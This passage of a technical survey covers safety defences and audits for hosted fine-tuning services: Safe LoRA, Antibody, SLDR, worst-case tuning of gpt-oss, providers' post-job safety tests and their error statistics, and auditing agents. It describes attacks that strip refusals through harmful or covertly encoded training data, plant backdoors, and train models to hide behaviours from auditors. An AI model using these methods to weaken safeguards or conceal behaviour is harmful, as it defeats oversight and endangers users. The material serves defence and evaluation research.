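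Safe LoRA worked well when the training data was harmless. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca, it answered 86.67% of harmful requests without a standard refusal phrase. Safe LoRA reduced this share to 6.67%, and the model's score on a general conversation test rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. Mixing safety examples into the training data left the share at 80%, but this was a weak test of that method because only ten were added to about 50,000 Alpaca examples.

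Safe LoRA was also tested on a model trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. It changed about 11% of the layers and reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 45.45% to 8.79%. The summary score fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%, compared with 34% before fine-tuning. When the training data contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 9.70% to 3.94%, and the summaries were no worse.

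The method worked less well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the same mixed file, changing about 35% of the layers cut the share from 20.61% to 10.30%, while ten safety examples cut it to 8.48%. The threshold therefore needs to be set for each base model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which proposes repairing a tuned model by merging selected layers, reports trying thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 when applying Safe LoRA to Llama and Qwen models.

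It's not clear that the projection works for the reason given. It doesn't distinguish between moving forwards and backwards along a direction, so it would also leave an update of (−3, 4) unchanged, although that update moves the weights back towards the unaligned model. When the researchers projected every layer after training Llama 2 on purely harmful data, its safety and conversation scores were almost exactly what they had been before tuning. That is a good result for a harmful file, but it would also be expected if the projection had simply cancelled most of the training.

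### Giving suspect examples less weight

*Antibody*, published in March 2026, reduces the influence of harmful examples while training is under way. Nguyen and colleagues first prepare the base model so that harmful examples produce small gradients. During the customer's job, they then score each example by comparing two probabilities under the current model:

score = log(probability of the customer's answer ÷ probability of a standard refusal)

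An aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples should get low scores. Each example's weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over the batch. In a batch with two harmless examples that each score 2 and one harmful example that scores −3, the harmless examples each get about 49.8% of the weight and the harmful one gets about 0.3%. Ordinary training would give each example a third.

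In the main tests, the researchers used files of 1,000 examples, or 700 for the open-ended questions, with 20% of them harmful. They compared Antibody with ordinary training, with Booster, which prepares only the base model, and with Lisa, which alternates between safety data and the customer's data while limiting how far the weights drift. Each cell of the table gives Llama-2-7B's harmful-response rate on 699 requests, then its task accuracy, both in per cent. For open-ended questions, accuracy is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

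| Customer's task | Ordinary | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 36.29 / 92.70 | 22.94 / 92.51 | 14.31 / 92.59 | 1.48 / 93.55 |
| News topics | 34.57 / 85.40 | 20.93 / 84.50 | 15.88 / 86.70 | 1.24 / 87.30 |
| School mathematics | 23.94 / 10.90 | 5.86 / 9.23 | 9.06 / 16.27 | 1.24 / 15.07 |
| Open-ended questions | 39.48 / 61.43 | 11.44 / 57.62 | 36.91 / 65.24 | 24.18 / 58.10 |

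On mathematics, Antibody also reduced the rate from 14.54% to 0.62% for Qwen-2-7B and from 32.05% to 0.91% for Gemma-2-9B. Both models were slightly more accurate than after ordinary training.

It did badly on open-ended questions, the task most like an ordinary assistant's work. One possible reason is that the answers to these questions are prose, like the harmful answers, whereas a sentiment label looks nothing like a harmful answer. The longer training, 100 epochs instead of 20, probably isn't the cause, because the rate on mathematics stayed below 10% even after 100 epochs.

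The weighting accounts for only part of the protection. On mathematics, the first preparation of the base model lowered Llama 2's rate from 23.94% to 13.02%, the weighting lowered it to 4.44%, and an extra refusal loss in the preparation lowered it to 1.24%. Combining Booster with Lisa worked almost as well on average for Llama 2, and better for Gemma.

Antibody lengthened a typical job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours, and the provider would have to spend this extra time on every customer's job. Its protection weakened noticeably at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default. A hosted provider could forbid learning rates that high, although some customers would lose accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues leave preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning to future work.

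### Repairing the tuned model

Repairing safety behaviour after training lets the provider leave the customer's fine-tuning job unchanged. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines a small repair with a router that selects the requests that need it.

The researchers start with the base model and strengthen or weaken the weights of one layer at a time by 10% or 20%. At each setting, they count how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one about killing time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, strengthening layer 13 increased refusals the most, while strengthening layer 12 reduced them the most.

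One defence freezes the tuned model after the customer's training, then trains a LoRA add-on for two of its layers on 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. When a request arrives, a router compares the model's internal activity with its activity on known harmful and harmless prompts. If the request is closer on average to the harmful ones, the router activates the add-on. Otherwise the tuned model answers without it.

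The main tests used customer files of 1,000 examples (700 for open-ended questions), 10% of them harmful. BDS, one of the methods compared, estimates during training which examples are unsafe and gives them less weight. One-shot FT retrains the tuned model on a single chosen safety example. Each cell again gives the harmful-response rate and task accuracy as percentages. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers.

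| Model and task | Ordinary | BDS | One-shot FT | SLDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, sentiment | 11.4 / 92.4 | 1.6 / 91.6 | 3.9 / 90.5 | 0.0 / 92.4 |
| Llama 3.1, news topics | 14.3 / 83.0 | 2.1 / 81.5 | 4.1 / 76.0 | 0.1 / 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 12.3 / 72.1 | 1.7 / 75.6 | 4.7 / 75.3 | 0.0 / 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1, open-ended questions | 4.7 / 74.8 | 4.0 / 73.1 | 4.1 / 75.1 | 0.2 / 74.5 |
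| Mistral 7B, sentiment | 49.4 / 95.2 | 8.6 / 94.4 | 15.1 / 92.8 | 0.1 / 95.1 |

SLDR brought the rate after sentiment training to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It also kept the rate at 0.2% on Llama 3.1 when every example in the customer's file was harmful. The repair data and the main test both came from BeaverTails, but the rate was at most 1.75% on three other sets of harmful requests.

The choice of layers seems to matter less than the method's name, *Selective Layers Recovery and Dynamic Routing*, suggests. Repairing the chosen pair of layers gave a rate of 0.2% for Qwen and 0.1% for Mistral, while repairing other layers gave 0.9% and 0.2%. Most of the benefit probably comes from retraining on refusals.

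Task accuracy hardly changes because the router sends ordinary task prompts to the unrepaired model, which answers them as before. In one test, accuracy on news topics was 84.3% with the router and 72.7% without it. The router added about 5% to the time needed for each answer.

However, the weakened model still answers any harmful request that the router misses. In one test, the router separated harmful requests perfectly from news articles, but the two are easy to tell apart. On two kinds of disguised request, the repaired system gave harmful answers 61.53% and 15.53% of the time, compared with 66.82% and 12.94% for the base model. For these requests, the repair gave the customer roughly the protection they had started with.

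### Harmless files, adaptive customers and returned knowledge

Antibody and SLDR have barely been tested on the accidental damage that most customers are likely to cause. Both sets of experiments included files with no harmful examples, but those files did little damage even without the defences. In the Antibody experiments, Llama 2's rate was 2.05% after training on harmless mathematics without Antibody, and 0.95% with it. In the SLDR experiments, harmless sentiment data raised Llama 3.1's rate only from 1.5% to 1.6%, and SLDR lowered it to 0.1%.

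SLDR might still help if a harmless file did more damage, since it retrains refusals regardless of what weakened them. Antibody's weighting would help less, because if every example looks harmless, the weights should be roughly equal and the job becomes ordinary training. The results for *GR-SAP* and Safe LoRA are more useful here, because harmless data caused measurable damage in their tests.

These defences are mostly untested against attackers who deliberately adapt to them. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works might find a way around it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues say the same of their router, and they didn't test it against such attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tried harmful examples from a different collection and found that Antibody still scored most of them below the harmless ones, but nobody had written those examples to evade the defence. A hosted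 provider can at least keep its thresholds and reference prompts secret.

All four experiments measured willingness to answer, and none started with a model that had had knowledge removed. Adding refusals, during training or afterwards, wouldn't remove recovered facts from the weights. With SLDR, a factual question that didn't look harmful would go to the unrepaired model. Antibody might not detect the problem either, because a harmless file can bring back unlearned facts without containing anything the model would refuse.

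Safe LoRA might cancel some of the relearning along with the rest of the update, but it uses the directions of assistant training, which may differ from those of unlearning. A provider could instead compute V from the weights before and after unlearning, then check the result with Deeb and Roger's test.

### Anthropic's claim for Claude 3 Haiku

In July 2024, Anthropic announced in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that customers could tune its smallest Claude 3 model, and said that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs".

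The announcement doesn't describe the technique or give a harmful-response rate before or after tuning. It does report that, in a test on moderating online comments, tuning raised accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut tokens per query by 85%. The safety claim may well be true, since several of the methods above can keep harmful-response rates low with little loss of accuracy. But a customer can't tell from the announcement alone whether the claim covers harmless files, deliberately harmful ones or both.

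## Testing models before and after customers tune them

Before offering fine-tuning on a model, a provider can train the model towards a dangerous capability, as a malicious customer might, and measure how capable it becomes. If the provider's own experts can't make the model dangerous, customers with less skill and computing power probably can't either. Once customers start fine-tuning the model, the provider can also test each tuned version before anyone uses it.

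### The worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before releasing it in 2025. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, no such test had been reported for any other leading open-weight model as of August 2026.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI also tracks, because the model was not close to a worrying level of that capability.

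The researchers compared the result with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that was available only as a hosted service. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what anyone could already download.

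In biology, the tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and lower on the other tests. The one-point lead means little, since *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts o3 1.2 points ahead, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, also ranks o3 first. All the models scored above a strong PhD biologist's 63% on the multiple-choice test, but none reached the median expert's 42% at finding errors in published laboratory procedures. The tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though at least one other came close on most tests.

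On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the human experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have shown the refusals but not the knowledge behind them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and web browsing.

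They also checked whether an earlier attempt to limit gpt-oss's knowledge had worked. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of its pretraining data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets, which it had not done for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove every relevant document, a much stronger measure than halving a dataset. But it shows that a provider can't assume that cutting training data has removed a capability.

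Cybersecurity training raised gpt-oss's scores on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or handling tools badly.

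OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned gpt-oss was below the High level in both domains, and the results contributed to the decision to release it. The evidence that the release added little to existing risk is fairly strong. The researchers compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they hadn't tuned or given the same tools, which would have exaggerated its advance. The evidence that gpt-oss was below the High level in absolute terms is weaker, because a better-equipped attacker might have got further. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Three outside reviewers (two organisations and one researcher) made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk together even if each added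 little.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this kind of test as a necessary step before releasing open weights, since ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model could do. The method also suits hosted models, because a provider training without its service's restrictions should draw out more of a model's capabilities than a customer bound by them. The gpt-oss model card mentions earlier benchmarks on a maliciously tuned version of o4-mini, a model OpenAI offered to customers for reinforcement fine-tuning.

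A worst-case estimate applies only to the model and methods the provider tested. The gpt-oss results describe mid-2025 models, and OpenAI is retiring o3, the model used for comparison, on 11 December 2026. A provider has to repeat the test for each stronger base model and each new training method it offers.

### What providers test after each job

The test that OpenAI runs on every tuned model is much narrower. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists its 13 categories:

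- advice that breaks the company's policies, illicit acts, propaganda and violence
- hate, hate with threats, and threatening harassment
- instructions for self-harm, and expressions of intent to self-harm
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data

Each category has a pass threshold, but the guide doesn't give it. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. In a GPT-4o-mini job whose log Fraser and colleagues published, training took 42 minutes and the safety test another 13.

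Microsoft runs a simulated conversation with the tuned model and checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the model produces too much harmful content, Microsoft refuses to deploy it, tells the customer which categories were responsible and doesn't charge for the training. Customers can't change the thresholds. The service keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. Keeping so little protects the customer's privacy, but a model just inside the limit has the same record as one that produced no harmful content.

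Microsoft says the test uses Azure's built-in safety metrics. In its Foundry safety evaluations, which appear to be the same system or a closely related one, one GPT-4o model writes adversarial prompts and another labels the answers, according to a separate Microsoft note. To check the labels, Microsoft had people and the automated judge score the same material from 0 to 7, including 500 English texts for each kind of harm. The people and the judge agreed well on sexual content and self-harm but less well on violence and hate. Each text was a single exchange, so the comparison is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on longer conversations.

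A provider also has to decide which versions of a model to test. OpenAI saves a usable copy after each of the last three epochs, and the number of epochs can change how many harmful requests a model answers, so testing only the final version could miss a less safe copy. OpenAI's guide refers only to testing "the resulting model". Microsoft is more explicit about jobs that customers pause, where the saved copy can be deployed only after the safety evaluations.

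### Testing whether removed knowledge has returned

OpenAI's published list doesn't include a test for whether particular removed knowledge has returned. The closest category, illicit acts, covers advice on how to commit them. It tests whether a model gives that advice, so a model that has recovered the relevant biology but still refuses to answer could pass. Microsoft's four categories don't cover such knowledge.

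A provider could test for returned knowledge with WMDP, an existing multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It would ask the base model and the tuned model the same questions and compare their answers one by one. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced a Microsoft ranking of the models in its catalogue by their WMDP scores.

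Suppose there are 500 four-option questions on a subject that the provider removed. The base model gets 150 right (30%) and the tuned model gets 180 right (36%). The tuned model correctly answers 50 questions that the base model missed, but misses 20 that the base model got right. If these 70 changes were pure luck, gains and losses would be about equally likely, and the chance of at least 50 gains would be about one in 4,500. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but there are two others besides returned knowledge.

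A model's score on a removed subject may rise by six points after tuning because the customer trained it on multiple-choice questions, which can make it better at the format whatever their subject. The provider can check this by adding questions from a subject it never removed and that the customer's file doesn't cover. If the score on those also rises by six points, format is the likely cause. If it stays flat, the tuned model has probably recovered or learned something about the removed subject.

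The other explanation is that the base model knew the answers but refused some of the questions. The provider can rule this out by testing a version of the base model that it has trained not to refuse. OpenAI has made such versions of several recent models for its own tests.

Public questions are also weaker tests because a customer's file may happen to contain them. For the gpt-oss study, biologists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then introduced errors for the models to find. Writing new questions this way is expensive, but a provider could reuse them on every tuned model as long as it kept them private. Asking 500 multiple-choice questions would add little to the cost of a tuning job.

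A score that stays flat after tuning doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, since facts targeted by unlearning can stay hidden until further training uncovers them. If a customer starts a second fine-tuning job from the tuned model, the provider would need to repeat the test.

### How often a bad model passes by luck

A test uses a limited number of prompts to estimate how a model would respond to all the requests it might receive. Suppose a provider sends 100 harmful requests in one category and allows at most five failures. If the model truly fails 8% of the time, and each result is independent, the chance of exactly k failures is

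C(100, k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k requests fail. Adding up the chances for zero to five failures gives 18%, so almost one in five models this bad would pass. The table compares this test with one that has ten times as many prompts and the same 5% limit.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing, 100 prompts | Chance of passing, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
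| 2% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 62% | 54% |
| 8% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 12% | 1.5% | almost 0% |

More prompts help a great deal unless the model is very close to the limit, where the result remains roughly a coin toss.

A good model is also more likely to fail by chance when it is tested in many categories. A model that fails 2% of the time in each of 13 categories has a 98% chance of passing a 100-prompt test in any one category, but only about an 82% chance of passing all 13 if the results are independent. The provider would wrongly block nearly one in five such models. Raising the limit would block fewer good models but let more bad ones through, so the only way to reduce both errors is to use more prompts.

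Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model that should fail will pass. If a customer trained three models with a true failure rate of 8%, and the provider tested each on a fresh set of 100 prompts, the chance that at least one would pass is 45%. An honest customer could unknowingly get such a model through by retrying after a failure. The provider could keep a count of failed jobs on the same data and require a larger test after each one.

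Safety test results can also vary between runs on the same model. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on each model, the results generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals. One tuned Llama model responded to a racist request with a rebuke in one run and with the racist text in another. If there is some randomness in the model's word choice, a provider that asks each question once sees only one of the answers customers might get.

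### Behaviour that appears only in some contexts

Testing more prompts of the same kind doesn't help if the harmful behaviour appears on other kinds. The gpt-oss model card reports that the untuned model responded safely every time to an older test set of simple requests about non-violent illicit acts. On a newer set of conversations, mostly with several turns and closer to real use, it did so 69.2% of the time. OpenAI designed the newer set to be harder, so the number of turns may account for only part of the difference. But OpenAI also says its recent models do so well on the older set that it no longer gives a useful signal.

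A tuned model's behaviour can also depend on the customer's system message. Microsoft tells customers to keep using the system message they used in training, because the tuned model may otherwise perform worse. A safety test with a different system message, or none, may therefore produce different behaviour from what the customer's users will see.

The format of the questions can matter for similar reasons. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their models sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter after multiple-choice training. They suggest rewriting those questions in the format of the customer's task, so that the test resembles how people will use the model.

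Some complaints about blocked models might arise because a judge misclassifies incoherent answers as harmful. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a developer reports that OpenAI rejected a $500 job for harassment, although the training data concerned a specialised programming language and didn't contain "a single negative word". A model trained on that data might answer a hostile message with a fragment of code, which a judge could misclassify as harmful. The thread doesn't include the model's answers, so this is only a guess.

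A provider can make its test prompts more relevant by choosing them after looking at the customer's data, as the auditing agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* can. Customers know their own context best, and OpenAI advises them to run their own safety tests, but testing on a hosted service isn't always easy. While Fraser and colleagues were testing their tuned GPT-4o-mini models, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the safety test. They dropped those questions and continued. OpenAI has also scheduled its own testing tool to shut down on 30 November 2026 and directs customers to another product, Promptfoo.

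### Subtracting the base model's failures

A tuned model can fail a test because of faults it had before the customer trained it. In the newer set of conversations in the gpt-oss model card, GPT-4o responded unsafely to 42.7% of the conversations about non-violent illicit acts, and gpt-oss to 30.8%. If a test allowed unsafe responses to at most 5% of these conversations, both models would fail before any customer had trained them.

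The provider has to subtract the base model's failure rate from the tuned model's to find out what the customer's training did. Suppose the provider instead tests only the tuned model and blocks it if it fails more than 5% of the time. Tuning raises one model's failure rate from 6% to 8% and another's from 0.5% to 4.5%. The provider blocks the first, where training added two percentage points, and passes the second, where training added four and made failures nine times as common.

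The provider still needs the limit on the total, because a harmful answer does the same damage whichever stage of training caused it. But the provider can use the difference between the results before and after tuning to decide whether to repair the tuned model or the base model. This also keeps customers from searching their data for the cause of a fault that was already in the base model. The documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft describes only fixed thresholds for the tuned model.

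Small differences are hard to measure. With 100 separate prompts for each model, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of the difference between 6% and 8% is

√(0.06 × 0.94/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. To bring the standard error down to one point, the provider would need about 1,300 prompts for each model. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces the number, because many of them will get the same result from each model and contribute nothing to the difference. The provider has to test the base model only once for each version of the test, and can then reuse the result for every customer. It should also subtract category by category, since an improvement on hate could otherwise hide a loss on self-harm.

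### When the test changes

Developers sometimes get different safety test results from what seems to be the same job. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer tuned GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis, and the model failed OpenAI's safety test. The developer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, random seed and settings, and it failed too. The reply on OpenAI's forum was that the company had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again", and that developers might need to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

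The reply doesn't include the cause of the failure. The test could have become stricter, or the failure could have been chance, since even the same seed doesn't always produce an identical model. A technical fault seems more likely, because the same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where developers reported that the test itself had crashed. One of them asked for a release note explaining the problem and the fix, and was told there was no further information to share.

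The test appears as "refusals_v3" in that thread's error messages, which implies earlier versions. The test also broke down in 2026. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* describes a February job that finished training but failed because the safety test hit an internal error three times. A post on OpenAI's forum from 12 May, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, reports the same fault with GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Failing the job when the test can't finish is the safer choice, because otherwise a fault would release untested models. But customers need to know whether their model gave harmful answers or the test broke down, because only harmful answers are a reason to change their data.

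Deliberate changes to the tests are necessary because old tests stop being useful for newer models and providers learn of new kinds of harm, but these changes make results from different dates hard to compare. Even a change of judge can reverse a trend. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, one judge rated fewer answers harmful after five epochs than after one, while the other rated the model as complying with more requests.

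A provider can keep a few reference models, some safe and some known to be harmful, and run each new version of the test on them to tell whether a change in results comes from the test or from the models. It can also retest tuned models already in use. OpenAI keeps tuned models available until it retires the base model, so a model that passed an old version of the test can stay in service long after the company adopts a stricter one.

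## How data checks, model tests and combined audits compare

A data classifier checks only the customer's file, and the providers' safety tests check only the tuned model's answers. An auditing agent is an AI system that can examine both and query the base model before scoring the fine-tuning job for risk. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, published in October 2025, Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini ran agents with different sets of tools on the same jobs, which shows how much each kind of evidence contributes.

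### Thirteen jobs and six tools

The researchers tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight of the jobs reproduced published attacks: two prompt-based jailbreaks, two kinds of covertly encoded training, emergent misalignment, a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger), subliminal learning (the transfer of traits through apparently unrelated data) and a large file with a small harmful share. The other five had harmless purposes and used Alpaca, HelpSteer (a collection of helpful answers), texts linking proteins to diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

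All eight harmful jobs had passed OpenAI's checks, so the results describe hard cases. Ordinary screening would remove cruder ones first. OpenAI's public moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the harmful files, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a harmless dataset. A provider that relied on this classifier would have been more likely to reject the HelpSteer job than most of the harmful ones.

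The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, with written instructions but no special training. It had up to six tools:

- Data inspection shows the agent one example from the file at a time.
- Summarisation has a cheaper model read the whole file in chunks of 100 examples and report anything suspicious.
- Model questioning sends the same prompt to the base model and the tuned model.
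- The fixed benchmark sends a model the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study and returns its harmful-response rate along with the answers.
- The adapted benchmark sends those requests after the agent has changed the system prompt or the wording to match the training file.
- A Python tool lets the agent run its own code, for example to decode text.

The agent used the tools in any order until it had enough evidence, then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions described 0 to 2 as minimal risk, 3 to 4 as low, 5 to 6 as moderate, 7 to 8 as high and 9 to 10 as critical. To turn this score into a decision, a provider has to choose a threshold and flag every job that reaches it. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful jobs flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless jobs flagged.

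Egler and colleagues ran 20 separate audits of each job with each set of tools, making 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table gives detection rates at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioning | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data inspection | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Inspection and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
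| Inspection, questioning, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Inspection, questioning, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Inspection, questioning, summarisation | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Inspection, questioning, adapted benchmark, summarisation | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

### Why reading the file improves the tests

An agent that could only question the models found almost nothing, because several of the harmful models behaved normally unless the prompt resembled their training data. An agent that can also read the training file can see which prompts to try. The next table, taken from the agent's reports on five of the harmful jobs, gives the tuned model's harmful-response rate with ordinary prompts and with prompts adapted to the file.

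| Harmful job | Ordinary prompts | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based jailbreak | 10% | 84% |
| Another prompt-based jailbreak | 0.67% | 31.33% |
| Covertly encoded training | 14.33% | 34.67% |
| Backdoor | 6.33% | 40.33% |
| Small harmful share | 2.33% | 51% |

With ordinary prompts, the harmless jobs had reported rates between 1.67% and 7.33%. The harmful models' rates overlapped with these, so no threshold on a fixed benchmark could separate the two groups. With adapted prompts, every harmful model in the table had a rate far above that range.

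The agent also used the base model to check that the tuning had caused the behaviour. In the job with the 84% rate, the base model gave no harmful answers to the same adapted prompts.

Data inspection works less well when the harmful part of the file is rare or hard to recognise. The agent detected the job in which only 1% of the examples were harmful through the summarisation tool, which covers the whole file. It detected subliminal learning least often, even with all the tools, because the file contained almost nothing to form a hypothesis about.

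### Why more tools did not always help

Adding model questioning to data inspection lowered the detection rate from 23.1% to 20.3% at a 1% false positive rate, and from 18.1% to 5.6% with no false positives. More tools help the agent find real faults, but it finds them in harmless jobs too. If a few harmless jobs score high, the provider has to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them, and so misses many harmful jobs it would have caught.

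The detection rate with all tools is sensitive to the score of a single harmless job. At a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 audits of harmful jobs (56.2%) and one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs. To avoid that one false alarm, the provider would have to raise the threshold to 10, which only ten of the audits of harmful jobs (6.2%) reached.

Removing the Python tool cut the agent's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 56.2% to 4.2%, probably because a few more harmless audits got top scores. Python is unlikely to have made the agent 13 times as good, since detection rates with and without it were almost equal at a 5% false positive rate. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.811, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful audit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half.

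The combination of inspection, questioning and the adapted benchmark looks like a safer choice, although it didn't produce the headline result. It had the highest AUROC, 0.865, and its detection rate stayed between 45% and 58% at all three false positive rates.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An agent without access to the training data investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. One meant to steer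 the target model's internal activity towards honesty reduced it to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". A tool may produce useful evidence that the agent fails to use because it rarely calls the tool, can't separate the evidence from the noise or doesn't turn it into a hypothesis. Better tools are therefore only part of what a provider needs. However, every model in this benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results can't show how often an agent would wrongly flag an honest customer's model (the false positive rate).

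### Pooling ten audits

Audits of the same job often disagree, because an agent may happen to read unrepresentative examples or give too much weight to one odd answer. Egler and colleagues therefore combined audits from ten agents, which worked separately on each job and could only inspect the data and question the model. Another agent received the ten assessments, with the option to read the full transcripts and investigate further, and gave the final score.

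Pooling raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% when no false positives were allowed. The improvement was much smaller at a 5% false positive rate, from 40.4% to 55.8%. This pattern is consistent with pooling mainly removing stray high scores on harmless jobs, which matter most when the provider tolerates no false alarms.

Counting votes, a simpler kind of pooling, illustrates the effect. If a harmless job causes a false alarm in 5% of audits, and the provider acts only when at least five of ten independent audits raise the alarm, it would act on about one in 16,000 harmless jobs. The same rule would catch 83% of harmful jobs that a single audit catches 60% of the time, but only 3% of those that a single audit catches 20% of the time. Counting votes thus makes the hardest jobs even harder to detect. The final agent in the experiment didn't have to count votes, and could follow up a strong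 finding that appeared in only one of the ten transcripts.

Pooling the ten agents' scores can't correct a mistake they all make. If fine-tuning on a harmless file has weakened a model's refusals, most of the agents may detect the change and give the job a high score because of it.

A single audit that combined data inspection with model questioning took about 24 turns and several minutes. It cost about $1, while the tuning job cost $120 on average. Ten audits and a final one would cost at least $11, about 9% of the price of the job. But Qi and colleagues' ten-example job cost less than $0.20, so a single audit would cost more than five times as much as the training.

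Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With inspection and questioning, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of the harmful jobs and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%, both at a 1% false positive rate. Qwen 2.5 72B correctly gave the harmless jobs low scores but rarely got the harmful models to misbehave. Newer auditors would probably elicit more harmful behaviour but might also find more faults in harmless jobs.

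### Five harmless datasets

The 1% false positive rate is the least certain number in the study. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. But the audits weren't independent, because they covered the same five harmless jobs 20 times each. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's score varies on one file, but gives little evidence of how the agent would score other customers' files.

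If 45% of honest customers had files of a kind that the agent regularly flagged, a random sample of five customers would still include none of them 5% of the time, so the five jobs can't rule out a very high false positive rate among real customers. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, a provider would need to audit about 300 different harmless jobs without flagging any.

The researchers also chose the threshold of 9 using the same audits they used to report the detection rate. A provider that used this threshold on new customers might get a different false positive rate, because the customers hardest to judge, such as security firms and vaccine developers, may be more or less common than in the study.

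*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) shows how false alarms cluster in a larger sample. Its method looks for tasks on which someone has poisoned a model. In three runs on 48 harmless tuned models, with three tasks tested per model in each run, only four of the 432 task tests (0.9%) gave a false alarm. But a customer cares whether the whole model fails, and each run flagged one or two of the 48 models (2% to 4%). Three of the four false alarms came from one model, which had learned from its customer's task to use the word "record" in nearly every answer, so running the test again would not have helped that customer.

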